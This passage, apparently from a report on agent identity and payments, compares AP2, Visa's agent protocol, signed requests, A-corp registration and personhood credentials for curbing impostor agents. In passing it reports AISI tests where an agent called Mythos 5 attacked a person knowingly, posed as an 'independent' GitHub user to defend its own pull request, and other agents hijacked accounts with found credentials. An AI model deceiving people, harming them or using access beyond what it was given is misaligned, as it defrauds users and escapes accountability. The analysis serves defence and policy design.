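Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, records what a customer agreed to buy. If the customer is present, they sign the final basket and its price. If not, they sign instructions beforehand, such as to buy running shoes for at most $120 before Friday, and the agent has to stay within them. The shop and the bank can later use the signed record to settle a dispute.

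Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month later, mainly lets a shop recognise a legitimate shopping agent. The agent signs its requests, and the shop can look up the key to check the signature. The signature covers the shop's address and the time, so nobody can reuse it elsewhere or much later. Any website can use the same technique if the agent's operator publishes a public key for checking the signature on each request. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests this way.

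| Approach | What somebody signs | What the service learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation token, as in South | The bank signs a limited permission | Which user allowed which agent to do what | Whether the agent understood the user |
| Google's AP2 | The customer signs a basket or instructions | What the customer agreed to buy | Whether someone tricked the customer |
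| Visa's protocol | The agent signs its requests to a shop | That a recognised agent is shopping | Whether the customer will like the purchase |
| Signed web requests | The operator's software signs each request | Which operator's agent is visiting | Which user sent it |

NIST's draft project on agent identity covers many of the same questions, but it would start with agents inside an organisation, where somebody already knows who installed them.

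Adoption is at an early stage. In *SoK*, a review of the security of agents that trade and pay, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted reference implementation of AP2 in early 2026. They considered a protocol from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo the most mature of those they compared, because it was running on a live network. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) expects agents to spread first through cryptocurrency services, where they can avoid banks' customer checks.

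### An agent that doesn't sign

All of these schemes rely on agents to identify themselves. An agent impersonating Ana can open an ordinary browser, log in as her and leave its web requests unsigned. South warns that agents operating a browser bypass the controls that services build for software. The bank can't treat a missing signature as suspicious, because human customers don't sign their web requests either.

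Signatures can still help indirectly, by removing honest agents from the crowd. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 bank logins, about one alert in 106 involved a takeover once honest customers made 10% of their visits through agents. Suppose 90% of those honest agents now use a separate, signed login, and impostors can't get one. The other figures stay the same:

Honest sessions flagged = (9,990 × 0.9) + (899,100 × 0.005) ≈ 13,490

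Share of alerts that are takeovers = 900 ÷ (900 + 13,490) ≈ 6%

That is about one alert in 16. This is worse than the one in seven from before customers used agents, but the bank's monitoring is useful again.

Signing can show who is behind an agent only if operators benefit from it. If shops and banks use signatures mainly to block agents, operators will stop signing, and the agents that remain visible will be those with the least to gain from hiding.

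### Should agents be registered?

A law could require identification. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a legal entity called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which AI agents would run and humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate, and the law would treat any action without one as if the A-corp had not taken it. They think voluntary adoption will be insufficient and discuss legal mandates.

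The proposal addresses two problems. "Thin" identity connects an agent's action with a human, much as KYC connects a payment with a customer. The certificate would identify the A-corp, and the register would identify its owners. "Thick" identity distinguishes the agents themselves, so that the law can penalise the right one. This is difficult because software can copy itself, split up and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to solve this problem through self-interest. Agents need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so those in charge of an A-corp would share control only with agents that have the same goals. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, and the remaining ones would be stable enough for fines to deter them.

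The argument for thin identity is much stronger. The agent that entered Ana's details on a trade fair form left her with a bill for $9,000. If the organiser had required a certificate for bookings made by software, it would have known whom to ask for the money. An A-corp might even be able to open a bank account honestly, because US bank rules accept any entity with legal personality as a customer.

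But owners could use an A-corp to avoid paying for the harm it causes. If an owner puts $500 into an A-corp and it causes Ana $9,000 of harm, she may recover only $500. The proposal would hold owners responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but Ana would have to prove that they could. Compulsory insurance would protect her better. A criminal could also register an A-corp in the name of somebody like Luis.

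Thick identity relies on agents that weigh legal consequences before they act. AISI's experiments give reason for doubt, because Mythos 5 attacked even though it could say, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. A fine can't deter an agent that doesn't consider it during the task, though agents might be trained to do so.

Registration has the same weakness as signed requests, because someone who runs an openly released model at home can leave it unregistered and have it pose as a human. The law would let authorities punish that person if investigators found them, and it would give honest companies a common standard. A service that wanted to keep unregistered agents out would still need a way to recognise humans, which would mean using wallets and personhood credentials, with all their problems.

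### A bank application and a pull request

Suppose an impostor applies to a bank with Ana's stolen details and a forged picture of her licence. If the bank required a government credential, the application would fail, because the impostor has neither Ana's card nor her phone.

A personhood credential would have done less. It contains no name, so the bank couldn't tell that the impostor's credential wasn't Ana's. The bank would catch him if he applied again as somebody else, because his pseudonym there would be the same. But he would have a different pseudonym at every other bank, and the banks couldn't link them, because the credential is designed to protect honest customers from being tracked. With one credential, he could therefore apply once to each of 100 banks. If each application has a 0.1% chance of success, he can expect 0.1 false accounts, instead of the 10 he could expect from 10,000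 applications.

A delegation token wouldn't have affected him. It would help Ana's own assistant, which could fill in the form openly and ask her to approve it. The token could also expose an agent that applies in her name without her knowledge, but only if the bank asks every agent for proof of her consent and the agent discloses that it is an agent.

If GitHub had required a personhood credential for each account, Mythos 5 would have needed one real person's credential to submit the pull request in AISI's test and another's to defend it as an "independent" user, and nobody had given it any. It might have taken over an existing account instead, as agents in other runs did with credentials they found. A government identity check would have been just as effective, but it would have done much more harm to contributors who need their pseudonyms.

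GitHub is unlikely to demand either from everyone who wants to fix a typo. A project could ask for personhood credentials only from people who approve changes. In the earlier example of two reviewers, 18% of malicious changes passed because one attacker sometimes held both reviewing accounts. If the author and both reviewers each need a credential from a different person, an attacker working alone has to use his only credential as the author. Both reviewers are then independent, and the figure falls to 9%. An attacker with two willing friends could again control both reviewing accounts.

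The maintainers who dealt with Kai Gritun wanted to know that they were dealing with software, and a delegation token would have shown them. But the agent's operator could have declined to use one, and had a commercial reason to decline.

Fedora needed to know whether the man who wrote to say he had regained his account was its real owner. If the owner had enrolled with a personhood credential, Fedora could have asked the man for a fresh proof and compared its pseudonym with the one on file, without learning anything more about him. A match would have made it much less likely that an intruder was writing the emails. But the owner would also have passed the check if he had been running the agent all along.
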